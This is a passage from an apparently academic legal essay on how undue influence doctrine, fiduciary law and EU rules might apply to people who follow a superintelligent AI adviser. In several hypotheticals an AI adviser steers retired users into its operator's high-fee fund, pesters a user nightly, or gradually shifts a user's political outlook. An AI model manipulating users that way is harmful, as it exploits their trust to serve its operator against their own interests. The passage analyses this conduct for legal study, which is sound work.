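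The defence does not always depend on independent advice, either. In the High Court's *De Wind v Wedge* (2008), Elsie Wedge was seventy-two when she gave her son £54,818 from the sale of her house, which had been her only capital asset. Afterwards she relied on her sister for a home. Mr Justice Patten accepted that she trusted her son and that the gift called for explanation. Her solicitor also acted for the son and had not discussed the consequences with her in any detail, so his advice would not have freed her from influence if she had been under it. The judge still upheld the gift. Mrs Wedge's daughter had borrowed at least £70,000 from the son, who had got back only £20,000, and Mrs Wedge wanted to make up his loss. The idea was hers, and her reason for it did not depend on her son's influence. A user with a similar reason could defend a gift made on an AI's advice, even if no human could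 advise as well as the AI.

Finally, a claimant who proved everything the doctrine requires would gain only the right to undo the transaction, which would stand until she did so. People who are content with a decision seldom want to reverse it. The argument therefore shows at most that users could undo some of their larger gifts and bargains if they wished. The risk would fall on the recipients, who could not be sure of keeping the money.

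### Ordinary motives when everyone takes AI advice

This answer relies heavily on Lord Justice Lindley's phrase about the ordinary motives on which ordinary people act, and what is ordinary changes. If nearly everyone let an AI system decide what to do with their savings, "my adviser recommended it" might become an ordinary reason. Even a transfer of most of someone's money might then call for no explanation, and the presumption would no longer arise just when influence was greatest. Judges could instead compare the transaction with what people would do without AI advice. But then advice that was right for reasons few people could see would look odd, and every large transaction based on it would call for explanation.

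Courts have faced a smaller version of this problem in religious cases. In *Hartigan*, as Ridge recounts, the Hare Krishna society submitted extensive evidence about its scriptures. Justice Bryson accepted it and found that, under those teachings, Mrs Hartigan was not expected to give away her property because she had young children. He judged the gift of her farm partly by the standards of the community that received it, so the society's own evidence helped to defeat the gift. But the gift might still have failed if the scriptures had required it, since Miss Skinner still had to justify Miss Allcard's gifts despite the rules of their sisterhood.

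A motive need not count as ordinary just because it is common in the relevant group. Lord Nicholls accepted wives' guarantees partly because they are common, but also because wives have "good and sufficient reasons" to sign them. Lindley's examples of friendship, relationship and charity are also reasons to benefit the recipient. "My adviser told me to" is different, however many people could say it, because it only describes the influence the court is investigating. A judge who took this approach would ask what reasons the user had apart from the recommendation, and could still ask this if everyone took AI advice.

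The drawback is that some sound advice becomes risky to follow. Suppose an adviser recommends giving $200,000 to an obscure research group because of a forecast based on thousands of weak signals. The forecast is correct, but the donor cannot understand the reasoning behind it and can say only that the adviser has always been right before. The gift calls for explanation, and a court applying the reasoning in *Hammond* would probably set it aside. As advisers improve, more of their best advice may rest on reasoning that the people they advise cannot understand.

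The problem mostly affects gifts and dealings with the operator itself. Courts look for disadvantage as well as oddity, so an unusual choice of insurer hardly needs defending if it costs no more than the usual one. In *Nature Resorts*, the Privy Council confirmed that a contract with a third party is voidable only if that party had notice of the undue influence or the influencer was acting as its agent. So if the adviser tells a user to sell her house in March for reasons no estate agent could understand, a buyer who knows nothing about the advice keeps the house.

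### Influence that never ends

Delay ordinarily counts against a claimant only once the influence has ended, as it did when Miss Allcard left her sisterhood and when Mr Wu's wife died. The user of a superintelligent adviser may never stop using it, and it will outlast her, so delay may never count against her.

Law Journals' *Evans & ors v Lloyd & anr* (2013) describes how gifts made by a man named Wynne were unsuccessfully challenged after his death. The judge reasoned that if Wynne had been under undue influence, there would have been no basis for holding that it ended before he died. His failure to object during his lifetime would therefore not have protected the recipients, and delay could count only from his death at the earliest.

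If the same reasoning applied to an AI adviser that someone used for forty years, she could challenge a gift made in the first year at any time in those forty years, and her estate could challenge it after her death. But she would be unlikely to do so, because she would first have to suspect that she had not decided freely, and she would probably ask the adviser whether that suspicion was right.

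In the High Court case *Azaz v Denton & Anor* (2009), Yehu Azaz, a hospital doctor, said that he had handed over more than £100,000 and nearly all his possessions under the influence of Rena Denton, the spiritual head of a healing centre in Somerset. In January 1993 a solicitor had warned him and his wife very strongly against giving everything to the centre. The solicitor suggested that they keep some capital back and perhaps wait a year, but they refused. Dr Azaz claimed that he ignored independent advice because he was following Mrs Denton's teachings. He left the centre in December 2003 and did not seek to undo the gifts until May 2007.

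A person who never leaves may therefore keep the right for life without ever being in a position to use it. After her death the right passes to her estate's representatives, who may want something different. Mrs Quek had estranged herself from the children who later recovered her gifts. A user could likewise give money gladly, stay glad for the rest of her life, and have the gift undone for relatives who disliked her choice. Because laches has no fixed period, courts could reduce this risk by counting delay from when she had a fair chance to reconsider. But that chance would make little difference if she took the question straight back to the adviser.

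### Refusing treatment: *Re T*

Many of the most important choices people make on advice are not gifts or contracts, and a court cannot undo an operation. English judges apply a separate test to medical decisions, which the Court of Appeal set out in *Re T* (1992).

Miss T was about twenty and thirty-four weeks pregnant when she was in a road accident in July 1992. A few days later she was in hospital with pneumonia and severe pain, taking pethidine, a narcotic painkiller. Her mother was a fervent Jehovah's Witness and believed that blood transfusion was a sin. Miss T had never joined the faith. After some time alone with her mother, she told a nurse "out of the blue" that she did not want a transfusion. That night she was alone with her mother again in an ambulance, and shortly afterwards she repeated the refusal to a midwife. She asked a doctor whether something else, such as a sugar solution,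 could be used instead. He said there were substitutes, though they were less effective at carrying oxygen, and that transfusions were seldom necessary. She then signed a refusal form that nobody had explained to her.

Miss T's baby was stillborn, and her own condition became critical. Her father and her boyfriend went to court. Mr Justice Ward took evidence by telephone and declared at half past one in the morning that the hospital could lawfully give her blood. After a full hearing two days later, he found that her mother had influenced her but had not destroyed her power to choose. He still allowed the transfusion, because Miss T had not meant her refusal to cover an emergency in which she might die.

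The appeal judges upheld the trial judge's order but thought he had set the threshold for undue influence too high for a patient in her condition. Lord Donaldson said that a patient may accept even very strong persuasion, so long as it does not overbear the independence of the decision. He said doctors should ask whether she means what she says, or is saying it for a quiet life, to satisfy someone else, or because advice and persuasion have left her unable to "think and decide" for herself. They should consider how tired, ill or depressed she is, and how close she is to the person persuading her.

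Lord Justice Staughton did not think that the property and contract cases applied to medical consent. Every decision results from some influence, he said, and patients normally agree to operations because of what their surgeons tell them. Under his test, a decision is not a true one if outside influence has moved the patient away from her own wishes to a degree that the law treats as undue. The test is circular, as he came close to admitting when he said he could suggest nothing more precise. Lord Donaldson's questions are more useful because a doctor can put them to a patient.

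The presumption of undue influence therefore does not carry over to the patient who follows an AI adviser. Nobody has to explain her decision just because it is unusual. Lord Donaldson said that a choice most adults would not make matters only if there are other reasons to doubt the patient's capacity. But if she has been unduly influenced, her refusal of treatment is invalid from the start, whereas a gift stands until the giver challenges it. If she can no longer decide, doctors must then treat her in her best interests. If they have real doubts about the refusal and her life is at risk, they should go to court at once and not leave this to her family.

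### Protecting adults who can decide: *DL v A Local Authority*

Courts can also intervene when someone is still under another person's influence and has not asked for help. 39 Essex Chambers' *DL v A Local Authority & Others* (2012) summarises the leading decision. DL was in his fifties and lived with his 90-year-old mother and 85-year-old father, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Vulnerable adults still protected by High Court’s “great safety net”* (2012). The local authority alleged that he was violent and abusive towards his parents and controlled whom they saw. It also said that he had tried to coerce his father into transferring the house to him and had pressed both parents to move his mother into a care home against her wishes. DL disputed most of this, but the judges assumed it was true in order to decide whether they had power to act.

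They also assumed that both parents had mental capacity, so the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which governs decisions for people who lack it, gave no power to protect them. DL argued that adults with capacity are entitled to choose to live in risky circumstances. The Court of Appeal held that the High Court still had an older power to protect vulnerable adults. James Munby, who had been Miss T's barrister in *Re T*, defined this group in a 2005 judgment, in a passage set out in Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Inherent Jurisdiction Note* (2016). The group includes people under constraint, people subject to coercion or undue influence, and people who for some other reason cannot make a free choice or give real consent.

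The last category is broad enough to cause problems. 39 Essex Chambers illustrates it with diners who cannot read a Japanese menu or speak to the staff. They have mental capacity, but they cannot decide what to eat. A judge protecting them should find an interpreter rather than order for them. Someone who cannot follow any of a superintelligent adviser's reasons is in a similar position, except that there may be no interpreter who can explain them.

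Judges would be unlikely to treat every such user as vulnerable, for two reasons. Lord Justice Davis said that adults are entitled to be eccentric, obstinate and irrational, and that the state needs much more than an unwise decision to intervene. Any order must also be necessary and proportionate. Lord Justice McFarlane preferred orders that help people decide for themselves, though he refused to limit the court to giving them temporary breathing space.

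The power partly solves the problem of influence that never ends, because a public authority can apply to court while the person is still under it. A judge might order an AI adviser's operator to stop the system from raising a particular subject with the user for a month. But somebody would first have to notice a problem. DL's parents had contact with health and social care staff, whereas a contented user of an AI adviser may give nobody any reason to worry.

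### Four choices by one user

Suppose a man with $500,000 in savings has followed a superintelligent adviser for ten years and no longer checks what it tells him. He makes four choices on its advice. No court has decided cases like these, so the results are inferences from the English authorities, and a judge might disagree.

The adviser first tells him to leave his job for a better one with a company unconnected to the operator. The doctrine would almost certainly not reach this choice. People change jobs for ordinary reasons, and his new employer neither knows about the influence nor uses the adviser as its agent. He can resign if he regrets the move, but a court cannot give him back the career he left. Dr Azaz did claim compensation for abandoning medicine, but his lawyers also relied on duties of care that they said Mrs Denton owed him. Timing was a further difficulty, because his lawyers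 dated her influence from about October 1991, but his last hospital post had ended in January 1991 and he had told his financial adviser in 1990 that he meant to stop practising. The doctrine would be more likely to reach the job change in the example if the new employer were the operator and paid almost nothing.

He next moves $400,000 into a fund that the operator runs. People often put savings into funds, so the result depends heavily on the terms. If the fund is diversified, lets him withdraw at any time and charges 0.1 per cent, the operator earns $400 a year from him and there may be nothing to explain. If it charges 2 per cent and locks his money up for five years, the transaction calls for explanation, because the operator earns $8,000 a year and he loses access to most of his savings. The operator would then have to show that the man decided independently, which would be difficult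 after he had followed the advice for ten years without checking it. If the adviser put the operator's income ahead of the man's interests, he would also have a case under the wrongdoing view.

If the fund fell by a quarter, the investor could seek to undo the investment and get his $400,000 back in exchange for units worth $300,000. If it rose, he could keep the profit. Delay might not count against him while the influence lasted. A judge could adjust the order to prevent such a one-sided result, but the risk gives the operator a strong reason to send the investor elsewhere for advice before accepting his money.

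An unconnected company's fund would be much safer from challenge, because the investor would have to prove notice or agency. The UK Supreme Court's *Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank Plc* (2025) shows how readily courts find that a lender should have been alert to undue influence. Catherine Waller-Edwards's partner persuaded her to join him in a £384,000 mortgage. The bank knew that £39,500 of the loan would pay off his own debts, and the court held that this required the bank to take protective steps. But that rule concerns people who take on a partner's debts for nothing in return, which a lender can see from the transaction, whereas a fund manager cannot tell from an ordinary payment that an AI system recommended it.

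Giving $450,000 to a cause that the adviser favours is the choice most open to challenge. It takes 90 per cent of his savings, almost the same share as Mr Pritler gave Mrs Osborn. Charity is an ordinary motive, but few people give away nearly everything they have. The size of the gift may also count against it because, according to *Moursi v Doherty* (2019), the larger the benefit, the more likely it is that the giver trusted the influencer. The charity paid nothing, so it could lose the money even if it had never heard of the adviser.

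The charity's best defence would be evidence that the man had a reason to give before the adviser mentioned the subject. If his sister had died of the disease that the charity studies and he had raised money for it for years, he would resemble Mrs Wedge. Lord Justice Lindley said in *Allcard* that courts do not protect people from "the influence of enthusiasm on the enthusiast who is carried away by it", unless someone else's undue influence produced the enthusiasm. If the adviser had introduced the man to the cause and persuaded him that it mattered more than his retirement, the charity would have little to rely on. On the wrongdoing view, it should still keep the money, provided the adviser was honest and had nothing to gain.

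Finally, he refuses an operation because the adviser tells him that he will do better without it. His savings are irrelevant, and nobody presumes undue influence from his trust in the adviser. If he considered its reasons and found them convincing, his refusal binds the doctors even if it kills him. If he says only that the adviser is never wrong and he does not need to think about it, they have grounds to ask whether he can still decide for himself. While he is conscious, they can explain the risks and ask him again. A factual error could matter more than any influence. If he refused because the adviser told him, honestly but wrongly, that a drug would work as well, his refusal might not bind them. In an emergency, Lord Donaldson would resolve any doubt in favour of preserving life, so the surgeons might well operate even if the adviser had been right.

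## Who the influencer is when the adviser is an AI system

The man who gave $450,000 to charity on a superintelligent adviser's recommendation would have to tell the court whose influence he had been under. The adviser persuaded him, but today's AI systems are not legal persons and own no property, so he cannot sue it and it received nothing to give back. The operator may never have heard of the charity, and the charity has the money but influenced nobody. Miss Skinner both influenced Miss Allcard and held the railway stock. In *Wu v Wu* the mother had the influence and the daughter got the house, but the mother was a person, and a court could examine her dealings with her husband.

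Paterson and Bant (2026), in *The undue influence of AI assistants, agents and companions*, start from the fact that courts have generally applied the doctrine to influence between humans, whereas an AI system is not sentient and pursues purposes that humans have defined. They accept that AI services can improve people's decisions by combining expertise with insights from personal data, but private lawyers worry about the influence that reaches users through these services. *The Ethics of Interacting with Machines*, from CAIDE, the Melbourne research centre that Paterson directs, describes the article as exploring whether and how the doctrine can respond to dealings between AI services and consumers.

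If humans define the system's purposes, the company that offers it is the obvious candidate for influencer. This can be true even if a user trusts her assistant and barely knows the company's name, because people have long come to trust companies through whoever speaks for them. Mrs Hartigan trusted two representatives of the Hare Krishna society, and the society could not keep her gift. In *Lloyds Bank v Bundy* (1974), an elderly farmer relied on his bank's assistant manager when he gave the bank a charge over his farmhouse to support his son's business, and the Court of Appeal set the charge aside. In both cases, though, judges could ask what the representatives had said and known, whereas the AI company's staff may know nothing about a particular user.

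### Treating the operator as the influencer

Bant's earlier work, *'Systems Intentionality'* (2024), offers one way round this by arguing that companies show their states of mind through the systems, policies and practices they actually follow, so a judge need not find a guilty employee. Justices Gordon and Edelman of the High Court of Australia cited the model in August 2024 when deciding questions of corporate intention and knowledge, as Bant records in *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (University of Western Australia, 2024). The company in that case ran a college and had removed two checks that protected students from unsuitable enrolments. Bant and Paterson (2021), in *Systems of misconduct*, had already complained that courts look for predatory intention in cases of unconscionable conduct even where Australian consumer legislation does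 not expressly require it. Courts can look for that intention in a rogue salesman, but this approach does not work for a company whose misconduct lies in how it does business.

An AI adviser that talks to ten million people is part of how its operator does business. Suppose the operator trains it to maximise revenue, and it starts steering retired people into the operator's own fund, which charges 2 per cent. Even though no employee decided to target them, a court applying Bant's model could treat the steering as the operator's practice, certainly once the operator had seen the sales figures and left the adviser running. That would be harder to argue for the first week after release, when the pattern would have surprised everyone.

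Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, would not need to find out what the operator had in mind. They compare AI programs to agents who act for a principal but lack intentions. Their solution has two parts:

- where a legal rule turns on intention, courts should presume that the program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does
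- courts should hold the people and companies behind the program to an objective standard, which is usually reasonable care but rises to the highest care where the program does a fiduciary's work

Ayres and Balkin argue that nobody should owe a lower duty because they used an AI agent instead of a human one. They think the best reason for courts to look into a person's actual state of mind is to protect human liberty, since a speaker who feared liability for every honest mistake would say less. That reason doesn't apply to a program, which has no liberty to lose.

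They apply their approach to defamation and copyright. Undue influence needs less adaptation than either, because the impaired-consent and preventive views do not depend on what the adviser intended. On the first, a court examines the user's independence, and on the second, whoever gains must justify the gain. The wrongdoing view does need something like a motive, since Lord Nicholls's typical abuser prefers his own interests. A court could meet that need by ascribing an intention. For example, steering a client's savings into the operator's fund foreseeably enriches the operator, so a court could treat the advice as preferring the operator's interests to the client's. If the operator has no connection with the recommended fund, it has no such interest, and ascribing an intention does not help.

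Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, are less sure that AI systems lack intention. They draw on experiments in which AI agents persisted with goals and developed their own strategies, and propose factors for deciding when to treat such conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. This could matter most in cases of actual pressure. An AI adviser that brings up the same investment every evening until the user gives in resembles a relative whose demands a testator meets for the sake of peace and quiet, and treating the AI as a defective product would miss much of what went wrong.

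The comparison with agents can also hurt users, however. An assistant that buys things for its user is acting as her agent, and Ayres and Balkin say that a principal may not escape a contract by saying she did not know what the AI agent was doing. They cite a Connecticut statute under which two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual was aware of it. A user who lets her assistant invest at its discretion, and later finds $400,000 in the operator's fund, never made a decision about the fund that could have been unduly influenced. She would have to challenge her earlier decision to delegate, which she may have made freely, before she trusted the assistant with anything important. By the reasoning in *Allcard*, that earlier free choice should not excuse the operator from justifying the investment itself.

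### When an operator would owe loyalty

Ayres and Balkin assume that some AI systems do a fiduciary's work. In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, Marks (2026) asks which ones do. He begins with an older proposal, by Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain, to treat digital platforms as "information fiduciaries". Marks thinks the proposal never took hold in law because a platform has no defined purpose on the user's behalf, users delegate little of importance to it, and trusting it does not make them vulnerable in the way that trusting a lawyer does. Companies that market AI systems as advisers, therapists and companions cultivate the defined purpose, delegation and vulnerability that are missing with platforms.

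For Marks, the duty depends on how the company markets and designs the system, how the system presents itself in conversation, and how people in fact rely on it. The system's own words can therefore create the duty. If a budgeting app begins to tell a user that it is looking after her interests and that she can leave the large decisions to it, the company may owe her duties it never meant to take on. Marks places the duties on the deployer, the company that put the system in front of her:

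- loyalty, which rules out self-dealing, kickbacks and the exploitation of emotional reliance
- care, measured by what the company built the system to do and what it can actually do
- confidentiality

The deployer does not become her doctor or lawyer, and it owes these duties only for what the system undertook to do. But it could not use standard terms of service to avoid them. Marks believes that courts could recognise the duties now, without legislation.

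A user who proved all this would have proved most of what she needs to show a relationship of influence, but her complaint would not always be the same. An operator that secretly takes a commission from an insurer is disloyal even if the user compared six policies and made up her own mind, but in that case she has no claim in undue influence. With the $450,000 gift, the adviser had no stake in the charity. If its advice was also competent and discreet, the operator met all three duties, and the man can complain only that he did not decide independently.

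The contracts that users accept are an obstacle to Marks's proposal. Greenwood (2026), in *Loyal Agent Evals*, found that AI companies generally do not accept a fiduciary role in their consumer terms and more commonly put the risk of relying on the system on the user. Such terms are some evidence that an operator did not undertake to act for its users. They are much weaker evidence against a relationship of influence, because that depends on whether one party came to trust or depend on the other. It does not require an agreement to advise; Mrs Osborn, for example, had not agreed to be Mr Pritler's adviser.

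It may also be unclear which company is responsible. *AI Agents are not ready* points out that trainers, hosts, application developers and users all shape how an AI agent behaves, while American agency law assumes one principal and one agent. Ayres and Balkin would base each company's duty on its part in producing the system, as with manufacturers who each supply a component. The problem is smaller for undue influence, because someone who wants property back sues whoever has it, and that is usually not the firm that trained the model.

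Legislators could settle some of this. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026), a policy brief by Ella Genasci Smith, Victor Wu and Jennifer King, recommends a duty of loyalty for companies that develop or deploy consumer agents, particularly in areas such as finance and health care. According to Forkast, a trade news site, they think disclosure fails to protect consumers because conflicts of interest inside an agent are so hard to see. Forkast also reports that on 29 June 2026 US Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft of an AI AGENT Act, which includes fiduciary-style duties that users could not waive.

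### Recipients who paid nothing

When the money has gone to someone other than the operator, the user has to pursue that recipient. English judges decided in the 1750s that even an innocent recipient must return a gift obtained through someone else's undue influence. In *Bridgeman v Green*, a servant, George Green, had used his influence to extract £5,000 from his master, including £400 for Green's wife and £1,000 for Green's brother. Lord Wilmot accepted that neither of them had influenced anyone but still ordered them to repay the money: "Let the hand receiving it be ever so chaste", it had come through a polluted channel (quoted in Ridge 2023, *The Liability of Third Party Volunteers for Undue Influence*). In *Huguenin v Baseley*, Lord Eldon likewise refused to let the clergyman's wife and children keep what the widow had settled on them.

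The judges' reasons were mainly practical. If an influencer's relatives could keep such gifts, influencers would direct gifts to them. The influencer was also not personally liable for the giver's loss, so a giver who could not recover from the recipient would recover nothing. The first reason applies to an AI adviser wherever its operator has a reason to favour the recipient. A company could, for instance, train its adviser to recommend the company's own charitable foundation. The second reason applies fully, because an AI adviser has no assets.

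The case of the man's charity is different if nobody connected with the operator cares whether the charity prospers. That alone would not defeat his claim, since the Court of Appeal held in *Naidoo and Another v Naidu and Others* (2000) that undue influence can exist even where the influencer sought no personal benefit. But the court said that the wrong lay in a trusted person's abuse of trust, and the channel Lord Wilmot described was polluted by Green's own conduct. An adviser that gave honest and competent advice has committed no such wrong, so the man would have to rely on Birks and Chin's explanation of the doctrine.

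An operator that receives a gift on its own system's advice can hardly win by arguing about who the influencer was. If a court treats the operator as the influencer, the operator must show that the user decided independently. If a court treats the system as the influencer and the operator as a bystander, the operator is still a recipient who paid nothing, and its innocence does not protect it, just as innocence did not protect Green's wife. The operator can then argue only that the law recognises no influencer here, so a gift induced by an AI system can never be tainted. Lord Eldon's concern about evasion counts heavily against that argument, because any company could then avoid the doctrine by replacing its sales staff with software.

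### Lenders put on inquiry

Operators mostly sell to users and receive few gifts from them. A contract with someone other than the influencer is harder for the user to set aside than a gift, because the user has to prove that the other party had notice of the influence or that the influencer was acting as its agent. Judges have made an exception for lenders who accept guarantees.

In *Barclays Bank v O'Brien* (1993), Mr O'Brien told his wife that a second mortgage on their home was limited to £60,000 and would last three weeks. She signed without reading it. The mortgage secured the overdraft of a company he had an interest in, which grew to more than £154,000. The House of Lords held that the bank could enforce the mortgage against her only up to £60,000, although the bank itself had not lied to her. A wife who guarantees her husband's debts takes a risk for no apparent reward, which makes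 it more likely that he has misled or pressured her. The lender is therefore "put on inquiry", and must take set steps to have the risks explained to her or else bear the consequences of his conduct. On the same day, in *CIBC Mortgages v Pitt*, the House upheld a mortgage that a wife had signed under her husband's undue influence, because the lender believed that the couple were borrowing together to buy a second home and nothing suggested otherwise.

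*Etridge* extended the rule to anyone who guarantees another's debts outside a commercial relationship. In *Waller-Edwards*, the UK Supreme Court decided what happens when a loan is partly joint and partly for one borrower's benefit. Catherine Waller-Edwards had owned a £600,000 home with no mortgage and had £150,000 in savings. Nicholas Bishop, a builder, persuaded her to exchange both for a house he had not finished building, which the couple then remortgaged. The trial judge found that she had acted under his undue influence throughout. The bank did not know this, or that £142,000 of the loan would go to Bishop's former wife, but it did know that £39,500, about a tenth of the loan, would pay his own debts.

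The trial judge and two appeal courts looked at the loan as a whole and thought that a tenth of it was too little to put the bank on inquiry. Lady Simler held, and the other four justices agreed, that any amount that is more than trivial is enough. She reasoned that staff who process loans in bulk need a rule they can apply without investigating anyone's relationship.

Stevens (2025), in *UKSC on undue influence*, an email to fellow lawyers on the day of the judgment, called the law "a curious mess". He thinks talk of notice is misleading, because a bank that skips the steps can lose its security even if no inquiry could have uncovered the influence. He also wondered whether courts should undo loans at all because of a dependence the lender cannot know about. The answer depends partly on who can prevent the harm more easily. A bank makes thousands of these loans and can build the steps into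 its procedures, while a guarantor under someone's influence is badly placed to protect herself. But Stevens is right that the rule allocates a risk and has little to do with what the bank knew or should have found out.

The exception does not extend easily to AI advice. Suppose an AI adviser persuades a mother to guarantee her son's business loan. The bank is on inquiry because she is guaranteeing a relative's debt. Lord Nicholls said that a bank that skips the required steps is deemed to have notice of undue influence "on the part of the debtor", who here is the son, not the adviser. To rely on the adviser's influence, the mother would probably have to prove that the bank actually knew or ought to have known of it. An ordinary seller, like the unconnected fund manager, faces even less risk of having its contract set aside.

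The position changes if the seller pays the operator for each customer the adviser sends. The seller then knows that the operator has a reason to favour it, and a court might regard the operator as the seller's agent in making the sale. A simple rule for AI advice could borrow Lady Simler's approach and depend on that payment, which both companies would have on record. No such rule is needed when the operator sells its own fund, because the influencer is then either the operator, which is the other party to the contract, or the system through which the operator chose to sell, an arrangement close to agency.

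### European rules that need no human influencer

In reply to Stevens, the barrister Matthew Hoyle suggested leaving guarantees to the Financial Conduct Authority, Britain's financial regulator. Regulators have an advantage with AI systems too, because they can write rules for companies without first asking who influenced whom.

Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, a trader exerts undue influence by exploiting a position of power over a consumer to apply pressure, with or without physical force, in a way that significantly limits the consumer's ability to make an informed decision. The practice is unlawful if it significantly impairs the average consumer's freedom of choice and is likely to lead them into a transaction they would otherwise have avoided. The trader can be a company, and the consumer need not have trusted anyone. Since 2022, EU countries have had to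 give consumers harmed by such practices individual remedies, including compensation and, where relevant, the right to end the contract.

The Directive is of limited use here because its definition of undue influence requires "pressure". In *Orange Polska* (2019), a telephone company sent couriers to customers' homes with contracts, which the customers had to sign or refuse while the courier waited. The EU's Court of Justice held that this was not undue influence in itself, but could become so if the courier pressed them, for example by saying that they would get worse terms if they delayed. An app that badgers people into renewing a subscription might therefore exert undue influence. An AI adviser applies no pressure if its user follows its advice gladly, although her dependence on it might be enough for an English court to find undue influence. The Directive also covers only traders' dealings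 with consumers, so it would rarely apply to a gift to an unconnected charity.

Tjong Tjin Tai argues in *Contract Law and Persuasive Design* that part of the difficulty lies in contract law, which presumes free choice and tolerates a seller's skilful persuasion until it becomes an abusive practice. He finds hardly any theory of why such influence is acceptable or where it should stop. Lawyers could manage without one when the persuader was a shop assistant, but companies now design interfaces to influence choices and can personalise them for each customer.

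Article 5 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies if the system appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025. Companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

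The ban covers systems with the objective "or the effect" of distorting behaviour, and the Act's preamble explains that nobody need have intended the harm. The European Commission's guidelines discuss a system that learned manipulative techniques from its training data. The ban comes closer than any of the English cases to a rule about influence without a human influencer. But it requires significant harm, so it does not cover good advice, however completely the user deferred to it. The main sanction is a fine, and the Act does not undo the user's transaction. The retired investors might see their adviser's operator punished and still have to rely on national contract or consumer law to recover their money.

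The ban is also poorly suited to slow influence. A companion may come to influence someone over two years of ordinary conversation, without any single technique that an inspector could identify. Evidence of harm is also scarce. *Ethical and Legal complexities of regulating companion chatbots* attributes the uncertain path to legal accountability partly to the novelty of these services and partly to a lack of research on their effects, especially over longer periods. Tech Policy Press' *UK laws do not provide effective protection from chatbot harms* also finds significant gaps in British law. In one of its scenarios, a companion gradually reinforces a political outlook until its user becomes more intolerant. Equity provides no remedy there either, because the user has not given anything away or signed anything.

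### If AI systems could own property or owe duties

An AI system that could own property could be both influencer and recipient, as Miss Skinner was. For example, a lonely man might sign over his house to an AI companion he had talked to for ten years. A court could order the companion to return the house, and could presume undue influence in the usual way if he had depended on it. The preventive view would also apply more strongly, because the system could probably pursue its goals better with money, whatever they were, and so would have something like the temptation that Lord Justice Bowen wanted to restrain. If the man left the house to the companion by will instead, his relatives would probably fail to overturn the gift in England, because they would have to show coercion and years of agreeable conversation would not be enough.

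Ownership could also leave users worse off if an operator arranged for an adviser with few assets to hold the contracts and then argued that users should sue the adviser. Shruti Rajagopalan argues, in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), that legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient for governing AI agents. Corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have all been legal persons, but each acted through human officeholders whom a court could find, question and replace. An AI system that owned a house and managed it alone would have no such officeholder. Gervais and Nay also think that attributing an AI system's conduct to people and companies achieves the practical results that supporters of personhood want.

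An AI system could be given legal duties without being treated as a legal person. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey human laws. A system built that way might refuse to arrange a large gift from a user to its operator while the user was plainly deferring to its advice. If the system could tell deference from agreement, its refusal would help the user more than a right to sue an adviser that owned nothing.

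## Whether independent advice can exist beside a superior adviser

An AI system that declined to arrange a large gift to its operator would probably tell the user to talk to somebody else first. A careful solicitor would do the same, since advice from someone independent of the influencer is the usual evidence that a person decided for herself. Maher and Puttick (2020), in *Reconsidering Independent Advice*, point out that such advice can serve either to help the person understand what she is signing or to free her judgment from the influencer. Courts must also choose between asking whether the advice freed her and asking whether the other party had good reason to think it did.

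Maher and Puttick find that when an influenced person sues the influencer, English and Australian judges have long insisted that independent advice must actually have freed her from the influence. Courts are more lenient with lenders who take a guarantee from someone under a third person's influence. If someone relies on a superintelligent adviser, a human lawyer may still be able to inform her, but it is much less clear that any human could free her from the adviser's influence.

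### Why the advice in *Inche Noriah* failed

In *Inche Noriah v Shaik Allie Bin Omar* (1929), a very old Malay woman who could not read had signed a deed in April 1922 giving land in Singapore to her nephew by marriage, who managed all her affairs. One solicitor drafted the deed. Another witnessed it, after advising her in good faith and satisfying himself that she understood it and was signing freely. The trial judge found for her, a majority of the appeal court reversed him, and the Privy Council set the gift aside.

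The solicitor had not found out that the land was almost everything she owned, and he had not told her that she could keep it for life and leave it to her nephew by will. *Fiduciary Relationships*, a lawyer's summary of the case, gives the standard he failed to meet, which is that the adviser must know all the relevant circumstances and give the advice that a competent and honest adviser would give if acting only for the giver. For this reason, the Law Society of Ireland's practice note *the presumption of undue influence* tells solicitors who arrange independent advice to send the adviser a professional valuation, a list of the giver's other assets and an account of the family's circumstances.

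Judges have held later advisers to a similar standard. In *Vale v Armstrong, Armstrong* (2004), a man took independent advice and then transferred his house for less than it was worth. The court set the transfer aside because the advice had not made him understand how bad the arrangement was. In *Niersmans v Pesticcio*, a man with learning difficulties had given away a house. Estates Gazette's *Pesticcio v Huet and others* reports the court's view that a solicitor's involvement does not guarantee that a gift is safe, because the advice must be relevant and effective enough to free the giver's will.

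The Court of Appeal's *Goodchild v Bradbury & Ors* (2006) shows how little an independent solicitor can achieve in practice. Leslie Goodchild was seventy-seven when he gave his great-nephew Shane an acre of land beside his house as a wedding present. He could not look after himself and dreaded a nursing home, and only Shane and his future wife were willing to care for him. Shane had already agreed to sell the land to a friend, Stephen Hillier, for £1,800. Hillier chose the solicitor, who sent some of the letters meant for Mr Goodchild to Hillier's address. The solicitor saw Mr Goodchild alone for about two minutes, with the television on, and decided that he was acting of his own free will. The gift made it possible to build up to six houses on a shared drive, subject to planning permission, and reduced the value of Mr Goodchild's home by far more than £1,800. The solicitor mentioned this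 loss of value only briefly, in a late letter. The trial judge upheld the gift because Mr Goodchild said that Shane had not pressed him, but the Court of Appeal set it aside.

In all these cases the advice was too poor even to inform. Full advice may still leave a person under the other party's influence, as Lord Nicholls accepted in *Etridge*. In the earlier case of *Credit Lyonnais Bank Nederland v Burch*, a junior employee had guaranteed her employer's overdraft without limit. Lord Justice Millett said that to free someone from such influence, an adviser must know all the material facts and address the "propriety of the transaction", which means whether she would be wise to enter into it.

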